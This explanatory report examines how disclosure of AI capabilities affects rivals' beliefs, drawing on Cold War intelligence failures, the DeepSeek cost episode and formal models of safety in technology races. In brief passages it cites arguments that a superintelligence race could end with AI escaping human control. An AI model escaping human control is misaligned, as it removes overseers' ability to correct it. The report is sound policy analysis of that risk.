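# Disclosure requirements for government and industry statements about AI capabilities

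## What counts as disclosing an AI capability, and how can a rival be misled?

A capability disclosure requirement obliges a company or public body to report what its AI systems can do, often with some of the evidence. Such rules mainly concern frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, though each law defines the category differently. The best-known developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Governments, especially those of the United States and China, also have a stake because many officials regard these models as a source of national power. Developers and governments decide how fast to build and how long to test partly based on what they believe their rivals have, and much of that belief is based on what those rivals say.

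Rivals rely on statements about AI because they can observe so little directly. In *Policy Roundtable*, a 2020 set of essays by Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues, the engineer Missy Cummings compares AI with navies. A rival could see a Cold War fleet at sea, whereas a software demonstration might have a team of people hidden behind it. The essay's low opinion of AI is long out of date, but AI capabilities are still hard to check. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) covers the race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most mental work. In it, the political scientist Sarah Kreps points out that AI has no equivalent of a missile count, since the progress that matters is in datasets, proprietary code and private computing clusters.

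Competitors can easily misjudge each other's AI capabilities. A competitive misperception is a false belief about a rival's capability, or about how far ahead or behind the rival is, that changes what someone does in the competition. A false belief that changes nobody's plans is harmless and doesn't count as one. Whether disclosure would prevent competitive misperceptions depends on what developers and governments disclose, to whom, and whether anyone can check it.

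### Claims and the data behind them

A capability claim is a statement about what an AI system can do, or how far a developer or country has progressed. Capability data are the evidence behind the claim, such as test results, test conditions and the computing power used. For example, "Our model finds software flaws better than human experts" is a claim, and the data behind it would include which programs the model searched, how many false alarms it raised and how much help it had. A rival that gets only the claim has to guess these details.

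A test score reported without the conditions of the test is closer to a claim than to data. Since late 2024, developers have built models that can reason at length before they answer. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) note that this makes it harder to know what a model is capable of, because it can do many tasks that it fails at low effort once it has enough computing power to think them through. The score therefore depends on how much computing power the model was given and on elicitation, the effort and tools that testers use to draw out its best performance. Without those details, a competitor cannot tell whether a score reflects a cheap, repeatable ability or an expensive one-off.

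Statements about internal models, which a developer has built and may be using but has not released, are even harder to assess because outsiders cannot run their own tests on the models. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that one such model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding 2026) uses this announcement to show how a safety warning can also be news of technical progress. Unofficial claims can prompt competitors to act too. Ding cites OpenAI's own account of how it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumors of a breakthrough elsewhere.

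Disclosures can also cover inputs, such as money, chips, electricity and computing power. Outsiders can observe some of these without the developer's cooperation. Kreps lists computing footprints, published evaluations and model disclosures among the indicators that would let rivals follow each other's progress while the code stayed secret. Pruet and colleagues propose two measures for whole countries: the rate at which a country can keep producing model output of a given quality, and the time it would need, after a political decision, to direct its computing power to a national purpose. But inputs are only a rough guide to results. Cummings warned that observers tend to rank countries and companies by what they spend, regardless of what the money has bought. A cost figure can also be misleadingly low if it covers the final training run but omits the earlier experiments.

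Forecasts are the hardest claims to check. In a single collection by Kreps and colleagues, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Karl Mueller, writing on deterrence, did not expect AGI before the 2030s, and Kreps put it 15 to 30 years away. No reader could have checked any of these predictions at the time. When the forecaster runs a frontier developer, listeners will also wonder whether the forecast rests on an internal model they have not seen.

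### Speakers and audiences

A company making statements about itself knows the facts better than anyone and has reasons to distort them. Mueller advises a country that leads the race not to oversell the military potential of AGI to a nervous rival, but concedes that Washington has fairly little say in the matter. Companies and individuals who want investment in the sector have strong incentives to oversell it.

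A government describing its own AI capabilities is often further from the evidence, at least where private firms build the systems. It may also want to impress voters, attract capital or deter an enemy. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Donald Trump's insistence that the United States is leading China "and all others". Such boasts can be useful even when they are empty. Cummings argued that a country may gain simply by acting as if it had advanced AI, since others may then spend heavily trying to match something that does not exist.

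A government making claims about a rival's AI is in the weakest position to know the facts and may have the most to gain from alarm. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American warnings about China through official statements, including a 2021 report in which the National Security Commission on AI said that China's "plans, resources and progress" should concern all Americans. Companies supply some of the material for such warnings. Transformer cites a New Yorker report that OpenAI's Sam Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started a Manhattan Project for AGI, and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. The Internet Governance Project (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI executives privately warned Washington that Chinese firms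 were closing the gap by "distilling" American models, or training their own systems on those models' output. The warning may have been accurate, but outsiders could not contest it because it was private, and a law requiring developers to report on their own models would not have covered it.

The same statement also means different things to different audiences. Suppose a fictional company, Halden, announces that an unreleased model has found 300 unknown flaws in hospital software in one week. Investors see a product that hospitals will pay for. Hospital security staff want to know which programs have the flaws and when patches will arrive, and care little how the model found them. The public wonders whether hospitals are safe, and perhaps who allowed Halden to build the model. A competitor whose own model found 40 flaws in a similar search concludes that Halden is a generation ahead and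 starts its next training run two months early.

Now suppose that Halden's announcement was true but left out that Halden used an enormous amount of computing power and that thirty engineers spent the week throwing out false alarms. The omission did not harm the hospitals, and investors might complain about the cost. The competitor, however, has changed its plans for the year in response to a lead that Halden may not have.

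Reactions to Mythos Preview were about as varied. Anthropic restricted access to the model and launched a program, Project Glasswing, to help defenders patch the affected systems. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". JPMorganChase (2026), in a report on US-China competition, took Mythos as a sign that one model could widen the capability gap between rivals overnight. The announcement's effects are less clear. OpenAI soon expanded its own restricted-access program for cybersecurity tools, but that program had been running since February, and Ding cautions that public records cannot show whether Anthropic's disclosure changed OpenAI's release schedule.

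### What a rival can get wrong

Overestimating a competitor is the error that people worry about most, because it gives a developer a reason to hurry. Brundage notes that in 2025 the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind each said the company might relax its safeguards if others did so, which makes beliefs about competitors part of a formal safety decision. Frontier developers were also giving outside testers between a few days and a few weeks with a new model, while two years earlier companies had sometimes held a model back for many months. Brundage allows that some of this change came from safety processes maturing. The evidence shows how a false belief about a competitor could lead a developer to cut a test short, but it doesn't show that this has happened.

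Between states, an overestimate can do more harm because it may provoke a preventive attack. Mueller considers this the path to conflict most relevant to a race for AGI, and describes it as a state's attempt to halt or impede a rival's "real or imagined progress". The attack could be a missile strike on a data center, a cyberattack, the covert sabotage of a chip plant or the assassination of researchers. The smaller and more deniable methods are harder to deter, since the attacker may expect to escape blame. Mueller does not consider such attacks inevitable. China's leaders, for instance, might be content to let American firms develop AGI first and then copy them.

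Underestimating a rival tends to produce complacency and later surprise, both of which Pruet and colleagues name as harms of poor awareness. But a developer that wrongly thinks it is comfortably ahead may also test more patiently than it would if it knew the truth. That benefit lasts until the rival's next release, and the rush afterwards could be worse than a steady race.

A rival that is roughly right about the other side's AI capabilities can also misjudge the gap if it is wrong about its own or uses a different measure. Rendall and colleagues argue that AI is harder to count than planes and missiles, so two governments are likely to reach different conclusions about the balance of power, and both might enter a war expecting to win. Beliefs about how quickly the gap could change matter as much as beliefs about its current size. Pruet and colleagues imagine two nations, one of them permanently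 behind. If AI brings its advantages gradually, the nation that is behind has no strong motive to attack, because it would lose more by attacking than by waiting. The motive grows if a decisive advantage could arrive abruptly. On this reasoning, believing there will be time to respond is stabilizing, and the same six-month gap could be tolerable or alarming depending on what the nation that is behind expects to happen in that time.

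The remaining error is misjudging the technology itself. Leaders may dismiss superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, as science fiction. Rendall and colleagues point out that this may make a preventive war less likely but may also lead states to underestimate the risk of AI escaping human control. Leaders can also expect too much of AI. The political scientist James Fearon, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, argues that AGI would not free any country from the threat of nuclear retaliation. If he is right, a government that takes extreme measures to stop a rival from getting AGI first has overestimated the stakes, even if it has accurately measured the gap between them.

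Accurate beliefs can sometimes increase the danger. Pruet and colleagues warn that a clearer view of the other side can embolden a state that discovers it would win, or expose a weakness that an enemy can exploit. In Ding's formal model, a competitor sometimes speeds up after a truthful safety warning. Kreps and Brundage differ on how much of the danger comes from misperception. Kreps holds that uncertainty drives miscalculation, and that a fast race in which the competitors can see each other might be more stable than a slow, opaque one. Brundage thinks the speed itself is the problem. If so, much of the danger would remain even with better information.

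### How disclosure varies

Disclosure may be required or voluntary. When it is voluntary, competitors have to consider that the developer chose what to publish, and they may draw different conclusions from an impressive result than from silence. A requirement limits that choice, but the developer can still decide which tests to run and how much effort to put into drawing out the model's capabilities, unless the rule covers those decisions too.

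Disclosure may also be public or confidential. Public disclosure reaches everyone, including rivals. Confidential reporting goes to a government body or another trusted recipient, and rivals are not meant to see it. Confidentiality protects secrets and gives a competitor less reason to speed up, but it also leaves the competitor's false beliefs uncorrected unless the recipient passes something on. Many disclosures are partly public and partly confidential. With Mythos Preview, Anthropic published its warning and a summary of test scores, and sent the details of unpatched flaws through coordinated disclosure, the practice of telling those who can fix a flaw before telling the public.

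Finally, someone may have verified the claim, meaning checked it by a method that does not depend on trusting whoever made it. Who does the checking matters, since an American agency's confirmation of an American company's results might satisfy investors in New York but persuade nobody in Beijing. The scope of the check matters too. An inspector could confirm that Halden's 300 flaws were real without asking about the thirty engineers.

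Legislators and regulators wrote most existing disclosure rules to make AI safer or to protect consumers or investors, so any effect on a rival's beliefs is incidental. A safety rule might require Halden to report that its model can find dangerous flaws, and an investor-protection rule might punish Halden for giving a false number. Halden could comply with both without mentioning the computing bill, the one figure that might have stopped its competitor from moving a training run.

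## Have rivals misjudged each other's technology, and do they misjudge AI?

Halden's competitor is fictional, but real governments have changed their plans because of false beliefs about a rival's technology. The best-documented cases are American. In the 1940s scientists feared a German atomic bomb that Germany had stopped trying to build, and in the 1950s officials expected hundreds of Soviet bombers and missiles that never appeared. Declassified records let us compare these beliefs with the facts. The AI cases are recent, and the evidence about them is mostly public statements and market reactions.

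### The German bomb

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, which the physicist Leo Szilárd had helped write, warning President Franklin Roosevelt that an atomic bomb might be possible. *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* (Wellerstein, 2015) describes fear of Germany as the first motive for bomb research in both the United States and Britain. Many of the most worried scientists were Jewish refugees from Europe, and they had good reason to worry because German scientists had been the first to split the uranium atom. Roosevelt approved an atomic program in October 1941, and by 1944 the Manhattan Project was taking up 0.4 percent of American GDP.

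By then Germany had long since given up on building a bomb. Belfield (2022), in *Are you really in a race?*, dates the decision to June 1942. Albert Speer, who ran German armaments, and the physicists advising him thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war. Germany also needed the raw materials and workers elsewhere, and Werner Heisenberg, the program's leading scientist, could not guarantee that the explosion wouldn't ignite the atmosphere. German research continued on a small scale, and the Allies continued to fear it, as the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb* recounts.

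The Germans misjudged their rivals too. Samuel Goudsmit, who led an American scientific intelligence mission to Germany, told a Senate hearing after the war that top German physicists had thought atomic weapons "a hundred years away". According to TIME, they also assumed the Allies were even further from success. The Germans therefore saw no need to hurry, even though the Americans were about to succeed and were rushing to beat a German program that barely existed.

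Disclosure could hardly have corrected either belief during the war. Germany had no reason to announce that it had given up, and nobody in Washington would have trusted the announcement. Only a spy could have revealed the truth, and one may have. *Did the Allies Know in 1942 About Nazi Germany's Poor Prospects*, a conference abstract, cites a 1986 book by Arnold Kramish, who wrote that Paul Rosbaud, a British secret service agent, had reported the German decision to his handlers. There is little documentation for this. If Kramish was right, the scientists at Los Alamos never received the information that mattered most to them, even though the British had it.

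Einstein came to regret the result of signing the letter on a false belief, but he did not think he had been foolish to hold that belief. In 1947 he told Newsweek, in a remark that Silver quotes on the website 19FortyFive, that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known the Germans would fail. In 1954 he told the chemist Linus Pauling that signing had been the "one great mistake" of his life. Belfield repeats that verdict, but Pauling's note of the conversation, as quoted by the Israeli website Madan, also records Einstein's excuse that "there was some justification" because of the danger that the Germans would make such bombs. In 1952, according to National Geographic (2017), Einstein had written in a Japanese magazine that he "did not see any other way out".

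### Bombers and missiles

At a 1955 air display, the Soviet air force apparently flew the same ten M-4 heavy bombers, which NATO called Bisons, past the reviewing stand in different formations. Western observers concluded that they had seen at least twenty and that the Soviet Union might therefore have forty. The ten were probably the only Bisons in existence, according to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*.

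The trick worked because American analysts had little other evidence. In 1954 they had projected about 100 Soviet heavy jet bombers by the middle of 1959. In March 1956 they projected 400 Bisons and 300 Bears, a second type of heavy bomber, for the same date. They warned in the CIA's *Soviet Gross Capabilities for Attack on the US and Key Overseas Installations* (1956) that they could not "say with confidence" that the Soviet Union would have such forces. The Soviet Union built fewer than 100 Bisons in all. Even in mid-1961, they estimated the whole Soviet long-range force of heavy bombers and tankers at about 150.

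Belfield connects these estimates to the growth of the American bomber fleet, which passed 2,500 aircraft in the same years. In July 1956, however, American U-2 spy planes photographed nine Soviet long-range bomber bases and found no Bisons at any of them, while the US Air Force believed there were almost 100. The White House used the photographs to resist Air Force requests for more bombers. This is the clearest of the historical cases in which correcting a false belief changed what a government did. Spying corrected the error, which the Soviet Union's own disclosure, the air display, had created.

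The missile gap began with two true Soviet announcements, of a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and of the launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, that October. In February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, falsely declared that his country had "organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles". *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a declassified CIA history, describes how the agency's analysts examined Moscow's statements about rockets and, in a June 1959 paper, accepted mass production as a fact.

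The first Soviet ICBM was a poor weapon. Crews could not store its fuel in the missile for long, and each launch site needed an enormous amount of supporting equipment. Around 1958 Soviet leaders apparently decided to deploy only a few and wait for a better model. But American analysts could see that the Soviets kept testing the missile, and reasonably expected them to deploy it. The analysts found no launch sites away from the test range, but their spy planes had not covered large parts of the country, so they did not take this as a sign that there were no missiles.

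The joint estimates of the American intelligence agencies came down slowly:

| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBM force expected in 1961 | Dissenting views |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Possibly 500 missiles by mid-1961 at the latest | |
| February 1960 | 140–200 launchers in mid-1961 | Air Force expected faster growth in later years |
| June 1961 | 50–100 launchers | Army and Navy: "a few"; State Department: 75–125; Air Force: at least 120 |
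| September 1961 | 10–25 launchers | Air Force: about 50 in mid-1961 |
| Later reconstruction | 4 launchers in mid-1961 | |

In June 1961, U.S. intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 ICBMs, according to the declassified text of the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). Individual agencies with access to much the same evidence gave figures ranging from "a few" to at least 120. Belfield, following the memoir of Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear war planning at the RAND Corporation, wrongly says the agencies discovered that month that the Soviet Union had only four. They cut their estimate sharply in September, in the document that appears as the U.S. State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). By then they had satellite photographs and the reports of Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel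 who told his American and British handlers that the missile gap was a hoax. The number four came from later analysis. Belfield's main point still holds, since by Ellsberg's count the United States had about forty ICBMs at the time.

A truthful Soviet count would have ended the belief in a missile gap, but Khrushchev gained from the exaggeration, and he was right to think that Americans would have trouble disproving it. Correcting the record also carried risks. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, gave a speech that showed the Soviets that the United States had seen through the bluff. Belfield argues that the speech humiliated Khrushchev and may have contributed to the Cuban Missile Crisis a year later. Part of this argument is weak, because Belfield treats the Soviet test of the largest bomb ever exploded as an immediate response to the speech, but Khrushchev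 had announced the test four days before Gilpatric spoke.

A true statement can also fail because the rival does not believe it. In November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States was giving up biological weapons, and his administration destroyed its stocks. Soviet leaders assumed that the Americans would cheat on the treaty that followed in 1972. Partly for that reason, Belfield writes, they cheated on it themselves and built the largest biological weapons program in history. Nixon had publicly and accurately disclosed the fact they had wrong, but they had no way to check it and kept their false belief.

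### Was it reasonable to assume the worst?

Belfield draws a warning for AI from the fears of a German atomic bomb and a missile gap with the Soviet Union. In each case, talented, well-meaning people believed they were racing a totalitarian enemy and supported what Belfield calls a sprint, a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which cost 0.4 percent of GDP. The enemy was not sprinting, so these projects mainly brought dangerous weapons into the world sooner. Belfield guesses that atomic bombs arrived perhaps a decade early and large ICBM forces about five years early. People who worry about AI could make the same mistake if they came to believe in an "AGI gap" with China. An American sprint at 0.4 percent of GDP would have cost about $84 billion a year when Belfield was writing.

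Belfield also thought the AI risk community resembled RAND in the late 1950s. Ellsberg described seventy-hour weeks at RAND, a sense of secret insight and young colleagues who declined its generous pension because they didn't expect to live long enough to collect it. Belfield had heard people in AI give the same reason for not saving for retirement. In the essay, Belfield advises readers to make sure that a race exists before joining it and to be wary when others insist on secrecy, and advises experts not to give up their influence too easily.

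An obvious reply is that Belfield has the benefit of hindsight. Nobody in Washington in 1942 could have known what Speer had decided, and if the fear had been correct and the United States had held back, Hitler would have had the only atomic bombs. Much of this reply appears in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (2022), which restates Belfield's two cases but concludes that the scientists "were surely right" to push for the bomb in 1942, given what they knew.

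Let *p* be the chance that a rival is racing and will win unless stopped, *L* the loss if it wins, and *C* the cost of a sprint, which the sprinter bears whether or not the rival is racing. If a sprint would reliably prevent the loss, it is worthwhile when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*. If *L* is ten times *C*, even an 11 percent chance justifies a sprint. At such odds, most sprints that followed this rule would turn out to have been unnecessary and would look foolish afterwards.

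The same arithmetic limits what disclosure can do. Suppose officials put the chance at 40 percent, and a rival's disclosure persuades them that it is only 20 percent. Their estimate is now more accurate, but they will still sprint because 20 percent is above the threshold. Disclosure changes their decision only if they trust it enough to lower their estimate below the threshold.

The case for assuming the worst is weaker for AI, though, because the sprint could be catastrophic. The Manhattan Project cost money and led to nuclear weapons sooner. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race to build superintelligent AI could end with people losing control of it, whoever finishes first. In the terms above, that makes *C* much larger. If a hurried project were half as likely to cause a disaster as a rival's victory, and the two outcomes were equally bad, officials would need to be at least 50 percent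 sure that the rival existed before sprinting. Someone who thinks the risk of losing control is tiny will set a much lower threshold, and so will care less about whether the rival exists.

Belfield's choice of cases is also a weakness, because an essay about mistaken races cannot show how common such mistakes are. Belfield does mention some underestimates. American officials, for example, expected the Soviet Union to need about a decade to build an atomic bomb, and it took four years. The cases show that able people with access to secret intelligence can be badly wrong about a rival for years, but not that a government which suspects a rival of racing is usually wrong.

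### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The AI episode that most resembles Sputnik came in January 2025. The month before, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had published a technical report stating that training its V3 model took 2.788 million hours of Nvidia H800 chip time, which would cost $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour. On January 20 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3 that performed close to the best American models on many tests. American companies were then planning to spend tens of billions of dollars on data centers, and many commentators treated $5.6 million as the full price of catching up with them. On January 27 Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any American company up to then. President Trump described R1 as a wake-up call for American industry.

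The figure covered only the final training run of V3. As DeepSeek's researchers had written in the same report, it left out their earlier research and experiments. It also left out salaries and the additional training that turned V3 into R1. In a September 2025 paper in *Nature*, the company's researchers put the cost of that additional training at $294,000. Anyone who read only that number could mistake it for the full cost of R1 and underestimate the cost by even more than people did in January.

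Dario Amodei, chief executive of DeepSeek's rival Anthropic, supplied some of the missing context at the end of January. He wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an American model from the previous year, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. By that comparison, DeepSeek had made a real saving, by a factor of perhaps four to nine, while the popular comparison with whole data-center budgets implied a factor of thousands.

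Before the panic began, DeepSeek had therefore disclosed the cost of its final training run, the method behind that figure and its main omission. A rule requiring it to publish the cost would have changed nothing. Its total spending on research and chips would have been more useful to know, but the company had reasons not to disclose details of its chips while the United States was restricting chip exports to China.

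A single social media post by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is weak evidence that the false belief led a developer to speed up. He wrote that R1 was impressive for its price and that OpenAI would bring some releases forward. But he had products to promote, and he may have been reacting to R1's real abilities, which anyone could test by downloading the model. The post does not show that OpenAI cut any safety tests.

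### GLM-5.2 and the American lead

In June 2026 another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, set off a similar argument. It was an open model, meaning that outsiders could download and run it. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* said it could carry out long tasks on its own as well as models such as Anthropic's Opus 4.8. It came out while the Trump administration was debating how Anthropic should release two more powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

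Americans who followed the subject closely disagreed about the model's significance. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months. Stanford University's AI Index suggested that Chinese models had largely erased the lead in quality. Pukar Hamal, who runs an AI company, replied that China lacked the advanced chips and the data to compete at the frontier. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, thought it "quite possible" that Chinese developers were keeping much better models private.

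These assessments partly addressed different questions. Sacks was measuring time, the AI Index was comparing the quality of models, and Hamal was considering the resources needed to build the next one. They could all be right about a company that has nearly matched current American models but lacks the resources to train the next generation. Stamos was worried about Chinese companies' internal models. Rivals can test what an open model can do, but they can't learn from it what the developer has kept back. More disclosure about GLM-5.2 would therefore have done little to address his worry, and no American law could make a Chinese company describe its internal models.

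The argument over GLM-5.2 therefore shows uncertainty and disagreement, but it is hard to call anyone's belief a competitive misperception. Nobody has a measurement, like the later count of Soviet launchers, to check the six-to-nine-month figure against. And nobody quoted by Axios said that a company had shortened a test or brought forward a release because of the model.

### What officials believe, and whether it matters

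Sacks's estimate is also typical of the public evidence about what officials think, because he offered it in a political argument and had a position to defend. Evidence about intentions has the same problem. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. In 2026 Rendall and colleagues saw an American belief that a race was already under way, but they did not think China was yet bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, Americans who believe in that race have made the mistake Belfield feared, though more about China's aims than about what its models can do. But Rendall and colleagues could be wrong, because they were judging China from outside, as American physicists once judged Germany.

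Better evidence would come from asking American and Chinese officials the same questions, such as how many months separate the two countries in AI and whether the other side is trying to build AGI first, and then comparing their answers with what later came to light. But serving officials in either country would have little reason to tell a researcher that their government had overestimated its rival. War games can also help, because organizers can give one team a false report about the other's AI and watch what the players do, but they can't show how often real officials believe such reports.

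Even a well-documented false belief may have less influence than it appears to. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), based on a 1968 talking paper, concedes that the agency's estimates "contributed" to the missile-gap crisis but denies that they caused it. The CIA had an interest in that conclusion, but the motives of the people who used the estimates independently support it. Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, point out that the armed services expected the estimates to affect their share of the defense budget, and that the Air Force, which stood to gain from a large Soviet threat, made the highest ones. Opposition politicians used leaked figures against President Dwight Eisenhower. After the Soviet successes of 1957, the United States started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programs at once, and many of them had supporters who would have wanted them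 anyway.

One way to tell whether fear of a rival caused a weapons program or merely excused it is to look at what people did after they learned the truth. Fear of Germany started the atomic bomb project, but by late 1944 some people at Los Alamos knew that Germany had no bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat asked to leave for that reason, but few of his colleagues did the same, and the United States dropped the finished bombs on Japan. After the missile gap closed in 1961, the United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Officials clearly used the new evidence to hold back spending only in the case of the bomber gap.

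AI companies have many reasons to move fast that do not depend on misjudging China. American developers compete with each other for customers, staff and investment, and they often have an accurate idea of how close their competitors are. Some have also found the Chinese threat useful, as Altman did in his 2017 pitch to intelligence officials. The largest American technology companies raised their spending on data centers after the DeepSeek panic, when the limits of the $5.6 million figure were widely known.

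## Is a race safer when rivals know each other's capabilities?

Correcting a rival's false belief about capabilities can make a race safer or more dangerous. A state or company that learns it is far ahead can spend longer on safety, while one that learns its rival is level with it has a new reason to cut corners on safety. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models both effects mathematically. It finds that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless decisiveness is high, meaning that a small lead in performance greatly raises the chance of winning.

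### A race between two states

In the model, two states compete to build a powerful and dangerous technology, such as advanced AI or a biological weapon. The same mathematics would apply to two companies. Each state starts with a capability, *x*, representing its research strength, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each then chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1, which is the probability that the technology works without a disaster if that state wins the race and uses it. A winner with *s* = 0.7 therefore has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

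Safety slows a state down. Its performance in the race, *k*, is its capability minus its safety level:

*k* = *x* − *s*

A state with a capability of 1.2 and a safety level of 0.7 has a performance of 0.5. A weaker rival with a capability of 1.0 can match that by choosing a safety level of only 0.5.

The better performer is more likely to win but not certain to. The chance that state 1 beats state 2 is

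*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂)))

where *m* is decisiveness. Suppose state 1 leads by 0.2. At *m* = 1 it wins about 55 percent of the time, barely better than a coin toss. At *m* = 6 it wins about 77 percent of the time, and at *m* = 20 about 98 percent. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect *m* to be low when researchers are still searching through a wide range of ideas, because luck then matters a lot, and high when a new technology is an improved version of an existing one.

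A disaster hurts both states equally, whoever causes it, and is worth 0 to each. Winning without a disaster is worth 1. If the rival wins without a disaster, the loser gets 1 − η, where η measures enmity. At η = 0.9 a rival's safe victory is worth only 0.1, hardly better than a disaster. State 1's expected payoff is therefore

*s*₁*P* + (1 − η)*s*₂(1 − *P*)

Cutting safety raises a state's chance of winning the race but also the chance that its victory will be a disaster. Each state chooses the safety level that gives it the best expected outcome, given what it thinks the other will do.

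### Three cases

Emery-Xu and colleagues solve the model for three cases. With no information, neither state knows even its own capability, so both choose the same safety level. With private information, each state knows its own capability but not its rival's. A strong state then expects to win and gives up some of its advantage to be safer, while a weak one takes more risk. With public information, both states know both capabilities, and their choices depend on the gap between them.

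The difference is easiest to see in the extreme case where the better performer always wins, because the paper's formulas then become simple. With private information, a state's safety level is *x* / (1 + η). With public information, the leader's safety level is the gap in capability divided by η, up to the maximum of 1. The leader wins in both cases, so its choice alone determines the risk. At η = 0.9 the formulas give these chances of disaster:

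| Capabilities of the two states | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 and 1.1 | 37% | 89% |
| 1.2 and 0.2 | 37% | 0% |
| 0.4 and 0.1 | 79% | 67% |

The leader has the same capability in the first two rows, so under private information it behaves the same way against both rivals. If it can see that its rival is at 1.1, it gives up nearly all its safety to stay ahead. If it can see that the rival is at 0.2, it can be completely safe and still win. In the third row, both states are weak. The leader takes risks under private information because it fears a stronger rival than the one it has, and learning the rival's actual capability makes it somewhat more careful.

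The paper compares the cases over all possible pairs by setting μ at 1.44 and η at 0.9 and varying decisiveness (*m*). At these values, public information is safer when *m* is below 6, and private information is safer when it is above 6.

Lower decisiveness favors public information because it removes most of the danger of a close race. When two states know they are exactly level, the model's equations give each a safety level of 2 / (*m*η), up to the maximum of 1. At *m* = 20 that is 0.11, and at *m* = 6 it is 0.37. Below about *m* = 2.2, both states choose complete safety because cutting corners would gain them too little. When capabilities are private, safety improves more slowly as decisiveness falls. A weak state cannot tell whether it is hopelessly behind or nearly level, so it keeps cutting corners at levels of decisiveness where it would have stopped if capabilities were public.

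With these numbers, secrecy has a modest advantage in decisive races. Solving the equations at *m* = 20 gives a disaster risk of about 55 percent with public information and a little under 50 percent with private information. As *m* grows without limit, the two risks meet again at about 49 percent. In the extreme case, widening the range of capabilities to μ = 2 gives 38 percent for public information and 30 percent for private, while narrowing it to μ = 1 gives 63 and 65 percent. High decisiveness therefore makes openness more dangerous only if capabilities are also spread widely enough that a state with private information would usually have been strong and fairly careful.

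The no-information case is always at least as safe as the private-information case, and in the extreme case with μ = 1.44 its risk is only 20 percent. States that know nothing about their own strength cannot tell whether cutting corners will help them. But this case is only a benchmark, since a developer that tests its own models learns something about its strength, and no disclosure rule could undo that.

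### Four historical races

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with four historical races. Two of them show that a close public race can be dangerous and a secret one can stay calm. President Eisenhower had given the American satellite program low priority, but he hurried it after Sputnik revealed that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead. South Africa built its first nuclear weapon in secret in 1979 and five more by 1990 without provoking a race.

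The other two examples involve wide gaps in capability. Most countries without nuclear weapons know they are far behind, and have accepted a treaty that gives them help with peaceful nuclear technology. In the missile race, Americans wrongly thought they were far behind and built missiles quickly. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that a credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented this buildup.

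The four cases show what the effects might look like, but they fit the model only loosely and don't test whether it is right. The United States kept adding missiles after it knew it was ahead, so a truthful Soviet count might have changed less than the paper suggests. The paper classes the gap between South Africa and a capable leader as small, but South Africa was far behind both superpowers. The space race was close and public, but a rushed satellite launch threatened few people outside the program.

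### When the loser is dangerous too

*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a more pessimistic model. In it, public information about capabilities makes a race more dangerous than private information does when enmity is high enough. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that this model assumes the best performer always wins, which is the extreme case in the table above. Their own model allows luck to affect the result, which is why the two models differ on secrecy. The models otherwise agree about a great deal, including the danger of close races and hostile rivals.

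According to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary, a working paper by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe finds that a wider gap lowers the risk between rivals with little enmity but raises it between bitter ones. The paper models a race that unfolds over time, with both sides knowing each other's capabilities throughout.

The simpler model suggests how a wide gap could be dangerous. In the extreme case, a laggard with η = 0.9 never chooses a safety level above 0.1, however far behind it is, because it regards a rival's victory as almost as bad as a disaster. This does no harm in the table because the laggard never wins, but it sometimes would if luck played a larger part in the race. At *m* = 6 and a gap of 1, the equations give the leader complete safety and the laggard a safety level of about 0.3. The laggard wins about 15 percent of the time, and the overall risk of disaster is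 about 10 percent, all of it from the laggard. In a race that unfolds over time, a desperate laggard might also launch an unsafe system before the leader is ready.

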